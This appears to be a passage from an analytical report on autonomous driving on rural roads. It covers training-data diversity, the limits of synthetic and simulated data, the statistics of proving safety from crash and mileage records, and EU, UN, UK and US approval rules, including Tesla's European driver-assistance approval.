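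The formula describes how precisely a team can estimate an average, not how much a model learns, but training experiments suggest a similar conclusion. *An Empirical Study of Pseudo-Labeling for Image-based 3D Object Detection* (2022) found that expanding KITTI, the dataset from around Karlsruhe, with clips from different scenes was more effective than taking more frames from the same images. *Modeling and Measuring Redundancy in Multisource Multimodal Data for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that removing repeated views of the same object from different cameras often left detection about as accurate. That supports removing duplicates, although the study did not compare routes.

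Enlarging a dataset without changing its mix is an expensive way to obtain rural data. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study from the chip maker NVIDIA, used over 8,000 hours of recordings from more than 10 countries. Only about 4% was rural, or roughly 330 hours of the largest training set. With that mix, a company has to record about 2,500 hours to get 100 rural ones. The study kept the same mix at every dataset size, so its results cannot separate the effect of more data from the effect of more varied data.

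Jaiswal (2026), in *Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization*, tried to separate the effect of geographic diversity from that of data volume. He trained models on 63,000 scenarios from either one dataset or a mix of two, then tested how well they predicted traffic in Miami and Austin. The mixed data reduced the prediction error by 16.5%. However, one of the two datasets came from Miami and Austin, and it would make up about three-quarters of a random mix, so much of the improvement could come from training on the test cities. A model trained on 200,000 scenarios from those cities alone did worse than the mixed one, but Jaiswal ran it only once and its training became unstable. He also measured each model's error in that model's own internal representation, which makes the scores hard to compare.

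*Don't Test Where You Trained* (Poh, Rösch and Stiller, 2026) provides better evidence on the value of local recordings. It compared models on 7,941 scenes that none of them had trained on, drawn from four cities. Some of the models had trained on other drives past the same places. Among models that used sensors, those trained without such drives scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower out of 100, mainly because they left the road or came too close to other objects. The difference was 1.5 points for a model with no sensors, which roughly indicates how much the other differences between the training sets mattered.

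The advantage was almost entirely local. For the model DiffusionDrive, it was 6.9 points where a training drive had passed and 0.7 points elsewhere. In a separate test, Poh and colleagues removed all Pittsburgh recordings from the training data, and two models lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh but less than one point in the other cities. An earlier study that also removed Pittsburgh data found no drop for another model, but its test included computer-rendered views away from the original path.

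If rural roads behave like these city streets, repeated recordings could suit a shuttle on a fixed route, while a service covering a whole county would need recordings from many roads. Researchers could test this directly by training two models on equal numbers of rural frames, one from a few roads and the other from many, and comparing them in counties absent from both training sets.

### Matching the remedy to the failure

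The remedies address different causes of failure on rural roads.

| Cause of failure | Most suitable remedy | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar objects look different | Recordings from many rural routes, with self-training to reduce labelling | The student copies the teacher's consistent mistakes |
| Objects occur in different proportions | Weighting or adjusted class probabilities | The data must already contain every class |
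| The software has no class for an object | New recordings and labels, with active selection to find examples | Selection cannot find an object that nobody recorded |
| A cue such as a lane line is missing | Labelled recordings of unmarked roads, or a map or other sensor | A model trained on a few roads may not recognise other road edges |

A developer may need to combine several of these methods. To detect cattle, for example, it might record farm roads, use active selection to find the frames with animals, and have annotators label them. Giving those frames more weight in training can then make up for their small number. If the list of labels has no class for animals, the developer has to add one first.

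## Can synthetic data stand in for rural recordings?

Synthetic data can supplement rural recordings, but there is little evidence that it can replace them. Synthetic images and scenes come from a game engine, simulator or generative model instead of a recorded drive. They are useful for rural driving because developers can create rare situations, such as a calf on a foggy bend, without waiting to record them. But in the most detailed rural experiment, from Weishi County in China, adding synthetic images improved only five of 13 object detectors and made seven worse.

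### Three ways to make a rural scene

An artist builds 3D models of the road, verges and vehicles, and a game engine draws them from the position of a car's camera. The developer controls the width of the road, the time of day and the place of every object. Labelling takes little extra work because the engine tracks which object each pixel belongs to. The Weishi team had its engine draw each scene a second time with one colour per class, and a script then put a box around each connected patch of colour. These labels can still be wrong, because two tricycles that overlap in the picture form one patch and may get a single box.

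Game-engine images still differ from camera images in texture, light and sensor noise. *RealDriveSim* (2025), which introduces its own synthetic dataset, reports that a model trained only on frames from the Grand Theft Auto video games scored a mean intersection over union of 45.1 out of 100 on real street images. The model scored 87.8 on cars but only 40.2 on terrain such as grass, and 17.9 on pavements. Terrain and pavements border the road, so a similar weakness on a country lane would affect how well the car finds the road's edge.

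Other vehicles in synthetic data can also move unrealistically, because simple rules usually steer them. *R3ST* (2025) avoids this by making its synthetic vehicles follow paths recorded from real traffic, but it covers only two urban intersections. A rural version would need recorded paths of tractors and the cars that overtake them. Much of the synthetic scenery is also urban. VIPER, a synthetic collection of more than 250,000 frames, shows complex urban landscapes, according to *A Comprehensive Review on Traffic Datasets and Simulators for Autonomous Vehicles* (Sarker, Maples and Li, 2024). *ForestSim* (2026) includes forests, hills and marshes, but as off-road terrain rather than public roads with traffic.

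A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. To make a new image, it starts with random noise and cleans it up step by step, guided by a text prompt, a map or an existing picture. Developers can use it to restyle images they already have. *SynDiff-AD* (Goel, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2024) used one to make images of conditions such as rainy nights for datasets dominated by clear days. The old labels still apply if the new image keeps the original layout, but they become wrong, without any warning, if the model paints grass over a ditch or moves the road edge by half a metre.

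Some simulators are built from recordings of real drives. *Unraveling the Effects of Synthetic Data on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) presents one called SceneCrafter, which uses Gaussian splatting. This technique fills a 3D space with small translucent blobs and adjusts them until the view from each recorded camera position matches the recorded image. The developer can then change the car's path and add traffic. Views far from the original path tend to be poor because no camera recorded them. *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks* also lists inconsistent lighting and a narrow range of backgrounds as weaknesses. A recording of one gravel road could yield hundreds of traffic situations, but they would all take place on that road.

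Each way of making synthetic rural scenes needs rural source material. An artist can model a combine harvester from photographs, even if no test car has ever recorded one. A reconstruction needs a recording of a rural drive, and a diffusion model needs rural images in its training data.

### The Weishi County experiment

*Object Detection for Autonomous Driving in Chinese Rural Scenes*, from July 2026, tested adding game-engine images to real ones. In February 2026, the researchers recorded about 145 minutes of video with a smartphone fixed to a car's dashboard. They drove roughly 85 km at an average of about 35 km/h, on a route that included paved county roads, market town centres and village streets. They took 4,720 images from the video and drew boxes around objects in 14 classes, including electric tricycles, low-speed four-wheelers popular with older people, and roadside stalls.

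They set aside 517 real images for testing and used 4,200 for training and validation. They then made synthetic images in a virtual rural area built in Unreal Engine, with the spacing of poles and stalls modelled on the real videos. Each of the 13 detectors was trained three times, with no synthetic images, with 2,100 and with 4,200 added to the real ones. Twelve are medium, small and nano YOLO models, and the other, RT-DETR-L, has a different architecture. The table gives their mAP on the real test images, where a box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least 0.5. The averages are calculated from the published scores.

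| Detectors | Real only (1:0) | 1:0.5 | 1:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four medium YOLO models | 0.725 | 0.736 | 0.705 |
| Four small YOLO models | 0.711 | 0.702 | 0.672 |
| Four nano YOLO models | 0.654 | 0.648 | 0.624 |
| RT-DETR-L | 0.736 | 0.692 | 0.691 |
| All 13 | 0.700 | 0.695 | 0.669 |

The researchers conclude that a moderate amount of synthetic data improves detection. Their best score supports this, since the medium YOLO11 rose from 0.733 with real images only to 0.758 at a ratio of 1:0.5. But the average score across the 13 detectors fell at that ratio, with five improving, seven getting worse and one unchanged. At 1:1, twelve did worse than with real images alone. The best real-only detector, the medium YOLOv5, scored 0.747, so a developer free to choose any detector would have gained 0.011 from the synthetic images.

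The paper gives results by class only for the 1:0.5 mix and five of the detectors.

| Class | Medium YOLO11 | Range over five detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.947 | 0.922–0.947 |
| Tricycle | 0.879 | 0.841–0.879 |
| Low-speed four-wheeler | 0.863 | 0.797–0.877 |
| Bin | 0.853 | 0.837–0.869 |
| Billboard | 0.839 | 0.822–0.849 |
| Street lamp | 0.812 | 0.786–0.812 |
| Pole | 0.798 | 0.737–0.798 |
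| Scooter | 0.782 | 0.737–0.800 |
| Tree | 0.775 | 0.705–0.775 |
| Person | 0.725 | 0.674–0.730 |
| Sign | 0.659 | 0.650–0.671 |
| Truck | 0.657 | 0.572–0.665 |
| Stall | 0.560 | 0.453–0.589 |
| Railing | 0.470 | 0.024–0.470 |

The detector scores almost as well on tricycles and low-speed four-wheelers as on cars, which shows that it can learn unfamiliar vehicles from a few thousand local images. The researchers credit the mixed dataset for these results. However, without scores for each vehicle type from the models trained only on real data, it is impossible to tell whether the synthetic tricycles helped.

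The top ranking depends on railings, which are rare in the test images but count as much as any other class in mAP. The medium YOLO11 scored 0.470 on railings and the medium YOLOv5 scored 0.211. Without that class, YOLOv5 would come first, with 0.784 against 0.781 for YOLO11.

### How far the experiment can be trusted

Adding synthetic images also makes the dataset larger. With 70% of images used for training, the real-only, 1:0.5 and 1:1 mixes have 2,940, 4,410 and 5,880 training images. Every detector made 100 passes through its training set, so the 1:1 models processed twice as many images as the real-only ones. Some of the gains at 1:0.5 could therefore come from longer training. The losses at 1:1 are harder to explain that way, since those models trained longest. A fairer test of the 1:0.5 mix would compare it with real-only models given either 2,100 more real images or 150 passes.

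Longer training may also explain the gains reported for other synthetic data. *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks* reports that models trained on a mix of real data and synthetic data from earlier methods do no better than models trained on real data alone when both train for the same number of epochs.

The Weishi researchers also trained the real-only models on a laptop and the mixed ones on a server. They say that differences between the machines, such as batch size (the number of images processed between updates), did not affect the comparison, but batch size can change accuracy slightly. The paper gives one score per detector and mix, with no range over repeated runs, so differences of 0.01 could be due to chance.

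A more serious doubt is that the paper does not say whether the test images came from different drives or roads from the training images. It says only that the researchers chose them to cover all 14 classes and a variety of surroundings. The extracted images are on average only 1.8 seconds and 18 metres apart, so the same stall can easily appear in several. If the team had split the images at random, about 86% of the test images would have had at least one immediate neighbour in the training set. All the scores would then overstate how well the models would perform in another county. This leakage would also favour the models trained only on real images, because only real images can show the same streets as the test. Synthetic data might look better in a test on new roads.

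All the real images come from one county, Weishi, in one month, between 11:30 and 17:20, and include no night driving or summer crops. The detectors started from COCO, a general collection of everyday photographs, and then trained on Weishi images. Without a city-trained detector for comparison, the study does not measure how much accuracy one would lose in Weishi. It also does not test whether synthetic images can replace real ones, because every mix contains the same 4,200 real images. Testing this would require comparing a model trained on, say, 500 real images and many synthetic ones with another trained on all 4,200.

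The best ratio of synthetic to real images probably does not carry over either. The Weishi team cites an earlier study that found the highest accuracy with four synthetic images for every real one. Another study it cites, on driving scenes in New Zealand, found that adding synthetic images improved every metric by about 3%.

### Diffusion models and rural hazards

Arun, Panchangmath and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim in *Enhancing Rural Autonomous Driving Performance with Diffusion-Augmented Synthetic Datasets*, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper. They used diffusion models to add realism to synthetic scenes with curves, hills and varied terrain. In the abstract, they report statistically significant improvements over both simple baselines and models trained on real data. They do not name the metrics there or give the size of the improvements, which could be small despite being significant.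 For example, if two models are each tested on a separate set of 10,000 images, failure rates of 10% and 9% differ significantly.

It is unclear from the abstract where the real data was recorded and whether the models were tested on real or synthetic scenes. If the real recordings came mostly from cities, the synthetic data may have given better results because it was rural, and real rural recordings might have worked better still. Testing on synthetic scenes would also favour a model trained on them.

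In *A Diffusion Model for Generating Safety-Critical Rural Driving Video Data*, Qin, Li and Liang (2025) scripted six rural near-collisions in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and exported a detailed map of each scene with the positions of the vehicles. From the map and a text description, Cosmos, a video model from NVIDIA, generated realistic dashcam clips of 120 frames. One clip shows a late reaction to a stopped car at night, and another shows a car sliding across the centreline in snow. With the same map and a different prompt, the model can redraw a scene in rain, fog or darkness.

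In the clip of a junction with traffic lights, the video did not follow the map closely, and Qin and colleagues suspect the complicated layout was the cause. Such errors matter for training because labels taken from the map would not match the video. All six scenarios involve another vehicle, so they leave out animals and cars that run off the road alone. The team had not yet tried the clips on a driving system, so there is no evidence so far that they improve one.

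The project also developed a separate model that predicts the next frames of a driving video. Although the project was devoted to rural hazards, it tested this model on Cityscapes and KITTI, which were recorded in and around German cities.

### Generated driving worlds in 2026

World models are generative models that produce a continuing scene and change it in response to a car's movements. Their published scores say little about rural roads. *Xiaomi Auto World Model* (2026) shows generated scenes with tigers and horses on the road, but takes its main measurements on nuScenes. One of them is the Fréchet inception distance (FID). A neural network converts real and generated images into lists of numbers, and FID compares the two sets. For a single number per image, it would be

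FID = (difference between the averages)² + (difference between the standard deviations)²

Xiaomi's model scored an FID of 7.04 on nuScenes (lower is better). But a low score on this dataset means that the images resemble streets in Boston and Singapore, so a model that produced perfectly realistic images of farm tracks would score badly.

The newer *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports a quality score of 78.0 for driving on a general video benchmark, the highest of the models compared. The score does not separate rural from urban scenes. *HelloWorld* (2026), which presents another driving world model, argues that to be practical, such a model must cover a broad range of situations and let engineers alter them deliberately, in addition to being visually faithful.

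### Testing a specified hazard

Synthetic scenes may be more useful for testing than for training, because a test can target one hazard and repeat it exactly. *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (2024) uses diffusion models to add conditions that a simulator lacks. Tests of driving decisions should be closed-loop, meaning that the software controls the simulated car and its actions change what the cameras show next. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes a world model fast enough to do this in real time. Unlike a fixed video replay, a closed-loop test on a gravel road can reveal a small steering error that grows until the car reaches the verge.

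A simulator can estimate how often a system fails when it meets a given hazard, but not how often it will meet that hazard on real roads. Suppose a car hits a calf in 2% of simulated encounters. That means one collision per 500,000 miles if real cars meet a calf every 10,000 miles, but one per five million miles if they meet one every 100,000. Running more simulations would not show which rate is right, because the engineer decides how often the calf appears.

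Even the 2% depends on how far away the engineer places the simulated calves. A car that needs 68 metres to stop from 55 mph can stop for a calf 100 metres ahead if it detects the animal at once, but braking alone will not keep it from hitting one 50 metres ahead. Moving some of the calves closer would therefore raise the failure rate without any change to the software. The distances should come from field observations, such as data from roadside sensors at crossing points.

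### Checking a simulator against rural drives

To find out whether a simulator is valid for rural roads, engineers can recreate real drives in it and compare the results:

1. Choose rural drives that played no part in building the simulator.
2. Recreate the road, weather, light and traffic of each drive.
3. Run the same perception software on the real and simulated sensor data, and compare what it misses and at what distance it detects each object.
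4. Let the driving software control the simulated car, and compare its speed, lane position and failures with those on the real road.

Differences between simulated and real camera images can inflate a driving model's measured error. In *A Low-Cost, Open Platform for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), researchers built a virtual copy of a miniature car's track. A driving model trained on real images strayed from its route in the virtual copy by an average of 28.0 cm. When the researchers passed the simulated images through a network that made them look more like the real camera's, the error fell to 13.1 cm. The driving model was the same, so more than half of its apparent error came from the look of the simulation. Training the network required 2,559 matched pairs of real and simulated images from that one track.

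Few real rural recordings are suitable for such checks, and those that exist have limits. Safe-D (2022), a US university research programme, released about two hours of camera and lidar data from rural driving. The lidar has a range of 75 metres, which a car at 55 mph covers in three seconds, so researchers cannot use the recordings to check whether a simulator accurately models the detection of fast traffic at 120 metres.

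Checking a simulator's predicted failure rate takes many real drives. The Iowa shuttle succeeded in 10 of 20 left turns onto a fast highway, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 30% to 70% for its true success rate. Simulated success rates of 35% and 65% would both be consistent with the road tests. For rare hazards, real crash footage could provide a partial check. R-SEAT's *Understanding Safety-critical Driving Scenes in Rural Roads* describes a planned set of rural crash videos labelled with what happened and why. R-SEAT, the research centre that funded the project by Qin and colleagues, could compare generated near-collisions with these videos.

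A simulator needs to be checked against real driving on rural roads as well as city roads, because it could predict braking at city junctions very well and still overestimate grip on gravel. EVMagz reports that, according to the British company Wayve, early internal tests of its world model GAIA-3 match real driving more closely, but the article gives no results by type of road.

### When the generator learned from city roads

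If a company trains both its driving software and its simulator on the same city recordings, both may be inaccurate on the same kinds of rural road. Suppose the software finds the road edge in 99% of images with a sharp kerb but in only 85% of real gravel scenes. A generator that has seen few gravel roads may draw them with edges as crisp as kerbs. The software would then score about 99% on the simulated gravel roads, and adding thousands more of them would make the wrong figure look more certain. Training on those images would not help the software either, because they contain no information about real gravel edges.

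Waymo (2026) notes that most simulation models in the industry learn only from the road data their company collects. Waymo's own simulator builds on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind, so it can draw on knowledge from outside the company's fleet. This probably weakens the circularity, since general video includes country roads. It may help less with lidar, which ordinary video does not contain. Lidar returns from gravel dust or tall grass would still have to come from driving data or a physical model of the sensor.

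This problem affects game engines less, because people can model a soft verge from measurements. But their designers can share a mistaken idea of which details matter and leave out, for example, the loose stone that forms a ridge between wheel tracks.

Real rural recordings kept out of the generator's training data can expose the error, whichever method a developer uses. In the gravel example, a few hundred labelled images would be enough to distinguish 85% from 99% if they came from many unfamiliar roads. If the simulator's figure matched the real one, engineers would have grounds for using the simulator to vary light and traffic on similar gravel roads, but they would need a separate check for snow.

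## How much rural evidence should be required before rural operation?

A fleet would have to drive about 192 million rural miles without a death to show, from deaths alone, that an ADS is safer than human drivers on US rural roads. No company is likely to drive that far on rural roads before it opens a service there, so regulators have to start with other evidence. That evidence requires far fewer miles, but each kind depends on an assumption that may not hold on rural roads.

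### Miles without a death

Suppose deaths occur independently and at a constant rate per mile. The chance of having none in n miles is then e^(−rate × n). Setting this chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound, the highest death rate still reasonably consistent with a clean record:

e^(−rate × n) = 0.05, so rate = −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

The bound drops below the human rate once n exceeds 3 divided by that rate. At the 2024 rates from NHTSA, this takes:

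Rural: 3 ÷ (1.56 per 100 million) = 192 million miles

Urban: 3 ÷ (1.01 per 100 million) = 297 million miles

The rural figure is lower because more people die per mile on rural roads. At the human rate, 192 million rural miles would produce three deaths on average, while the same distance in cities would produce 1.9. Driving that distance without a death is therefore stronger evidence on rural roads. In Arkansas, where the rural rate is 2.24 deaths per 100 million miles, 134 million miles would be enough.

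But a fleet that seldom leaves the city takes a very long time to accumulate rural miles.

| Rural share of the fleet's miles | Total miles needed to include 192 million rural ones |
|---|---|
| 31% (the US average) | 620 million |
| 10% | 1.9 billion |
| 2% | 9.6 billion |
| 0.5% | 38 billion |

For comparison, Waymo's published record through June 2026 covers 271 million driverless miles. A fleet would meet the rural requirement before the urban one only if more than 39% of its miles were rural.

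The calculation assumes that the software stays the same, although developers update it often. It also assumes that the fleet's rural miles resemble the rural driving that the claim covers. A clean record over 192 million miles of rural interstate would provide little evidence of safety on two-lane highways.

Deaths are not fully independent either, because one crash can kill several people. NHTSA counted 16,006 rural deaths in 14,442 fatal crashes in 2024. The table uses NHTSA's counts and mileage to show how the requirement differs when counting fatal crashes instead of deaths.

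| What the analyst counts | Human rural rate per 100 million miles | Rural miles needed | Urban miles needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.56 | 192 million | 297 million |
| Fatal crashes | 1.41 | 213 million | 316 million |
| Drivers in fatal crashes | 2.13 | 141 million | 204 million |

Drivers in fatal crashes are the fairest unit of comparison, because a fleet's record is a count of its vehicles that crashed. All three rates include motorcycles and heavy trucks, so a comparison for passenger cars would need further adjustment.

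A safe system can easily fail this test. An ADS with half the human death rate would have a 22% chance of driving 192 million rural miles without a death. If its rate were 80% below the human rate, the chance would be 55%. A regulator could allow some deaths, but the required distance would then grow to 304 million miles if one death were allowed and 404 million if two were. For a system with half the human death rate to have an 80% chance of passing, the test would have to cover about 1.25 billion rural miles and allow up to 12 deaths.

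### Less severe crashes and near misses

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so comparing injury rates requires fewer miles of driving. British rural roads, excluding motorways, have 287 reported casualties per billion miles, of which about 2.2% are deaths. Showing that automated vehicles have a lower casualty rate than human drivers would take about 10 million miles without a casualty. Showing the same for the death rate would take 476 million miles without a death.

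This substitute assumes that deaths fall in proportion to injuries. An ADS that halved the number of casualties on those roads would still have a higher death rate than human drivers if more than 4.4% of the remaining casualties died. That could happen if the system avoided most low-speed collisions but sometimes failed to detect a stopped lorry at 60 mph.

The severity of reported automated-vehicle crashes depends strongly on the road's speed limit. Teoh and colleagues judged that 18% of the reported crashes on roads with limits of 25 mph or less were, or might have been, serious enough to report to the police, compared with 44% on roads with limits above 45 mph. Counting only crashes with a serious injury or a deployed airbag makes severity more comparable but leaves far fewer crashes to analyze.

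Near misses, such as hard braking, are more frequent still. Using them requires assuming that the ratio of near misses to crashes is the same for the ADS as for human drivers, and the same on rural roads as in cities. A car that drifts off the road on an empty bend may not brake beforehand, so a hard-braking count could miss the type of crash that causes most rural deaths.

Tesla's case for its driver assistance system in Europe shows how hard it is to gather enough miles to compare crash rates. According to The News' *Tesla FSD Europe approval faces safety doubts*, a summary of a Reuters investigation, Tesla compared cars driven by its own professional engineers with ordinary owners' cars. The engineers had driven only tens or hundreds of thousands of miles with the system. At one injury crash per million miles, 200,000 miles would produce 0.2 injury crashes on average, far too few for a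 comparison. Tesla therefore used horn honking, indicator use and hard braking, some of which researchers called poor measures of crash danger. A professional driver may also brake more smoothly than an ordinary owner in any car.

### Borrowing from city results

Bayesian borrowing uses city results as partial evidence about rural roads. A simple version, the power prior, counts city data at a fraction a of their full value:

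estimated rural ratio = (rural crashes + a × city crashes) ÷ (expected rural crashes + a × expected city crashes)

The expected crashes are the crashes that human drivers would have had over the same miles on the same kinds of road. A ratio below 1 means the ADS crashes less often than human drivers do. If a is 0, the analyst ignores the city data, and if a is 1, the analyst treats city and rural crashes as interchangeable.

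Suppose a fleet has had 20 injury crashes in cities, where human drivers would have had 100, and three on rural roads, where human drivers would have had two. The table gives the estimated rural ratio and the probability that the ADS is worse than human drivers on rural roads, starting from a prior that adds no crashes of its own.

| Weight given to city data (a) | Estimated rural ratio | Probability that the ADS is worse on rural roads |
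|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 68% |
| 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.8% |
| 1 | 0.23 | Below 0.1% |

Even when the city data get a weight of only 0.1, a 50% excess of rural crashes becomes an apparent 58% reduction, because the discounted city data still contribute ten expected crashes and the rural data only two.

Three crashes instead of two could easily be chance, and the system might be safe on rural roads, but it is a mistake to claim over 99% confidence that it is. If the true rural ratio were 1.5, the estimate would probably stay below 1 until the fleet had driven about eight times as far on rural roads. By then it would have had about 24 rural injury crashes, where people would have had 16.

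Borrowing city data is more reasonable for crashes whose causes are common to both settings, such as drunk driving. Some methods set the weight of the borrowed data automatically, based on how well results from different places agree. If all those places are cities, their agreement doesn't show whether rural roads are similar. A regulator could ask for the estimate without borrowing, and for the weight at which the conclusion changes. In this example, the estimate drops below 1 once the weight exceeds 0.0125, so the favourable result comes almost entirely from the city data.

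### Scenario tests

A scenario test puts the system in a specified situation on a track, on a road or in a simulator. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs approval of automated driving in the EU, distinguishes ordinary traffic, critical situations such as heavy rain or low sun, and failures of the vehicle or its software. A developer can test a rural hazard thoroughly this way without waiting for it to occur, but relying on the results means assuming that the developer has listed the important hazards and knows how often each occurs.

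A system can pass many tests and still pose a large risk. If it avoids a calf in all 300 test runs, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 1%. Suppose cars meet a calf once every 10,000 miles and one in 20 of the resulting collisions kills someone. A 1% failure rate would then cause five deaths per 100 million miles, more than three times the death rate from all crashes involving human drivers on rural roads. The developer would need about 960 runs without a failure to bring the upper bound on deaths from this hazard alone down to that rate.

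### Staged expansion with monitoring

A developer can also open a small rural service, track its results and expand only if they are good. Scanlon and colleagues propose their local benchmarks partly for this kind of incremental evaluation, in which statistical evidence builds up as a fleet drives more.

Suppose a regulator allows a first stage of five million rural miles and stops the service if it reaches ten injury crashes. The table is based on the assumptions that human drivers would have one injury crash per million miles and that the ADS death rate rises in proportion to its injury rate.

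| ADS crash rate compared with people | Expected injury crashes | Chance of being stopped | Expected deaths over the full stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 5 | 3% | 0.08 |
| 1.5 times | 7.5 | 22% | 0.12 |
| 3 times | 15 | 93% | 0.23 |

This rule would detect a very dangerous system before it was likely to kill anyone, but it would usually miss one that was 50% worse than human drivers. The additional miles in later stages could reveal smaller differences. The method depends on the early roads resembling the later ones, so a company that starts on rural interstates would learn little about how its system performs on gravel roads. The method also requires counting both rural miles and rural crashes.

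### What approval and reporting rules ask for

The EU's regulation on automated driving covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area or along a predefined route, as well as automated parking. The area or route can be rural. The manufacturer must describe the ODD, the scenarios it selected, its acceptance criteria and how it shows compliance. It therefore needs evidence for rural roads if its ODD includes them, but a city service can leave them out.

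The regulation defines an unreasonable risk as one higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the ODD. This makes rural human driving the natural benchmark for a rural service. However, the definition refers to the overall level of risk, so if an ODD contained both city and rural roads, a manufacturer might argue that good city results outweighed poor rural ones. The regulation's articles set no minimum rural mileage and no rule on training data, and leave the technical requirements and their assessment to annexes. Manufacturers must report data on safety in use, and member states can still decide where the vehicles may operate.

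The EU also limits the size of these fleets through a small-series scheme for fully automated vehicles, which Europalov, a Norwegian site on EU law, describes as allowing up to 1,500 registrations of a vehicle type per year. A 2026 amendment lifted the limit for automated parking, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026). A fleet of 1,500 vehicles, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would need 2.6 years to cover 192 million rural miles if all its driving were rural, and 128 years if 2% were.

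A UN regulation will apply more widely, but it was not yet in force in early December 2026. The UN's vehicle-rules forum adopted it on 24 June (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The United Nations (2026) notified countries of the draft, numbered 185, on 30 July. Unless more than a fifth of them object within six months of that notice, it will take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

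The UN rules require an ADS to perform at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News (2026). Manufacturers need an audited safety management system, credible tests, continuous monitoring after launch and a safety case, which is a structured argument that the system is safe enough for its intended use. Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026) adds that a parallel draft global regulation requires them to describe the ODD. Japan's representative told the forum that the drafts rely more on these elements than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to meeting records published by GlobalAutoRegs. The amount of rural evidence will therefore depend heavily on what a manufacturer argues and what an authority accepts.

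The standard of a competent driver is harder to meet than the average human rate, because the average includes drunk drivers. The distance a system must drive without a death rises from 192 million to 275 million miles if it is compared with the US rural rate excluding alcohol-related deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles). The United Kingdom proposed that manufacturers explain how they apply the standard and take national differences into account, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). A manufacturer could compare the system with a model of a reference driver or with a description of good driving behaviour, and the two methods could give different results on a narrow country lane.

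Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses the standard of a careful and competent driver. An authorisation specifies the locations and circumstances in which a vehicle can drive itself, so a developer that wants to operate on rural roads has to show that its system is safe there. The Act sets no minimum rural mileage and no rule on training data. It leaves the detail to regulations and a government statement of safety principles, and it requires the government to monitor how authorised vehicles perform. One aim of those principles is to improve road safety across Great Britain as a whole, which could happen even if rural roads became less safe.

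The United States relies on reports filed after crashes. NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles since 2021, though it has excluded very minor contacts since June 2025. The order does not require companies to prove that they have tested on rural roads or to describe their training data, and Teoh and colleagues note that no national rule requires them to report mileage. Without miles by road type, nobody outside a company can calculate its rural crash rate from these reports. The reports also need cleaning before analysis, and Teoh and colleagues reduced 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents.

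### Does the EU AI Act require rural training data?

Article 10 of the EU AI Act comes closest to a rule on rural data, but it does not apply directly to vehicles that need type-approval. It requires the data used to train and test a high-risk AI system to reflect the geographical setting where people will use it, as far as the system's purpose requires. A training set collected only on city streets would probably not meet that requirement for an ADS that drives on country roads.

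However, under Article 2, most of the act, including Article 10, does not apply to products covered by certain older safety laws, including the EU's two main vehicle laws. Article 109 instead requires the Commission to take the act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes rules under the General Safety Regulation, the vehicle law on which the ADS regulation is based. The Commission could therefore add a requirement for geographically representative data to the ADS regulation. Until it does, an approval authority cannot rely directly on Article 10 to reject an ADS because its training data lack rural roads.

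### Driver assistance on European rural roads

European countries have already approved a supervised system for use on rural roads. In April 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), now called Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. The driver may take both hands off the wheel but must keep watching the road. Earlier hands-off approvals for BMW and Ford covered only motorways, according to RDW.

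The Dutch approval uses Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law, which provides for technology that existing rules do not cover. According to Traficom, the Finnish transport agency, the applicant must show that the technology is at least as safe as those rules require. Other countries may recognise the approval individually. Cook lists 12 that permit the system, including Italy, Belgium, Denmark and Finland, in *Tesla's driver-assist system wins provisional approval ahead of EU-wide vote*. Together they have close to 30% of the EU's population.

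Approval across the EU needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of the population. A committee of national experts may vote on 15 December, according to *Q&A* (2026) by the European Transport Safety Council, which campaigns for road safety. TechCentral.ie's *Tesla’s Christmas wish* reports that Germany supports EU approval, while France has said it will not authorise the system as it stands. If the committee rejects EU approval, the Dutch approval would lapse after six months, as would the national approvals that depend on it.

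Speed has been one of the main objections to Tesla's self-driving system. *Sweden may block EU approval of Tesla's self-driving software* (Vimal, 2026) reports that drivers could set the system to exceed the speed limit by up to 50%, and that Sweden's transport administration urged the EU to reject it unless Tesla removed this ability. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that Tesla has since cut the margin to 10% and that RDW approved the change in November. On a rural road with an 80 km/h limit, this lowers the maximum from 120 to 88 km/h. Regulators have also questioned how the system handles icy roads, according to EVMagz.

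There is little public evidence on rural roads. TechCentral.ie reports a Dutch statement from June that nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million km (15 million miles) with the system "without any relevant incidents". Even if all those miles were rural and nobody died, the 95% upper bound on the death rate would be 20 per 100 million miles, about 13 times the US rural rate for human drivers. Tesla's later collision counts cover over 100 million km in Europe, but they combine rural roads with city streets. Both records also depend on the supervising driver.

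A separate proposal to change the UN rules on driver assistance, described in ETSC's *Briefing*, would treat rural roads more cautiously. Systems could start manoeuvres on their own with the driver's hands off the wheel on motorways, but the driver would have to keep holding the wheel on urban and rural roads.

### Who should carry the burden of proof?

Supporters of faster approval argue that delay also leads to deaths. If an ADS drove 1% of US rural miles, or about 10 billion miles a year, at half the human death rate, about 80 fewer people would die each year. Elon Musk made a similar argument about Tesla's system, writing that delay in France "will result in deaths", according to The News.

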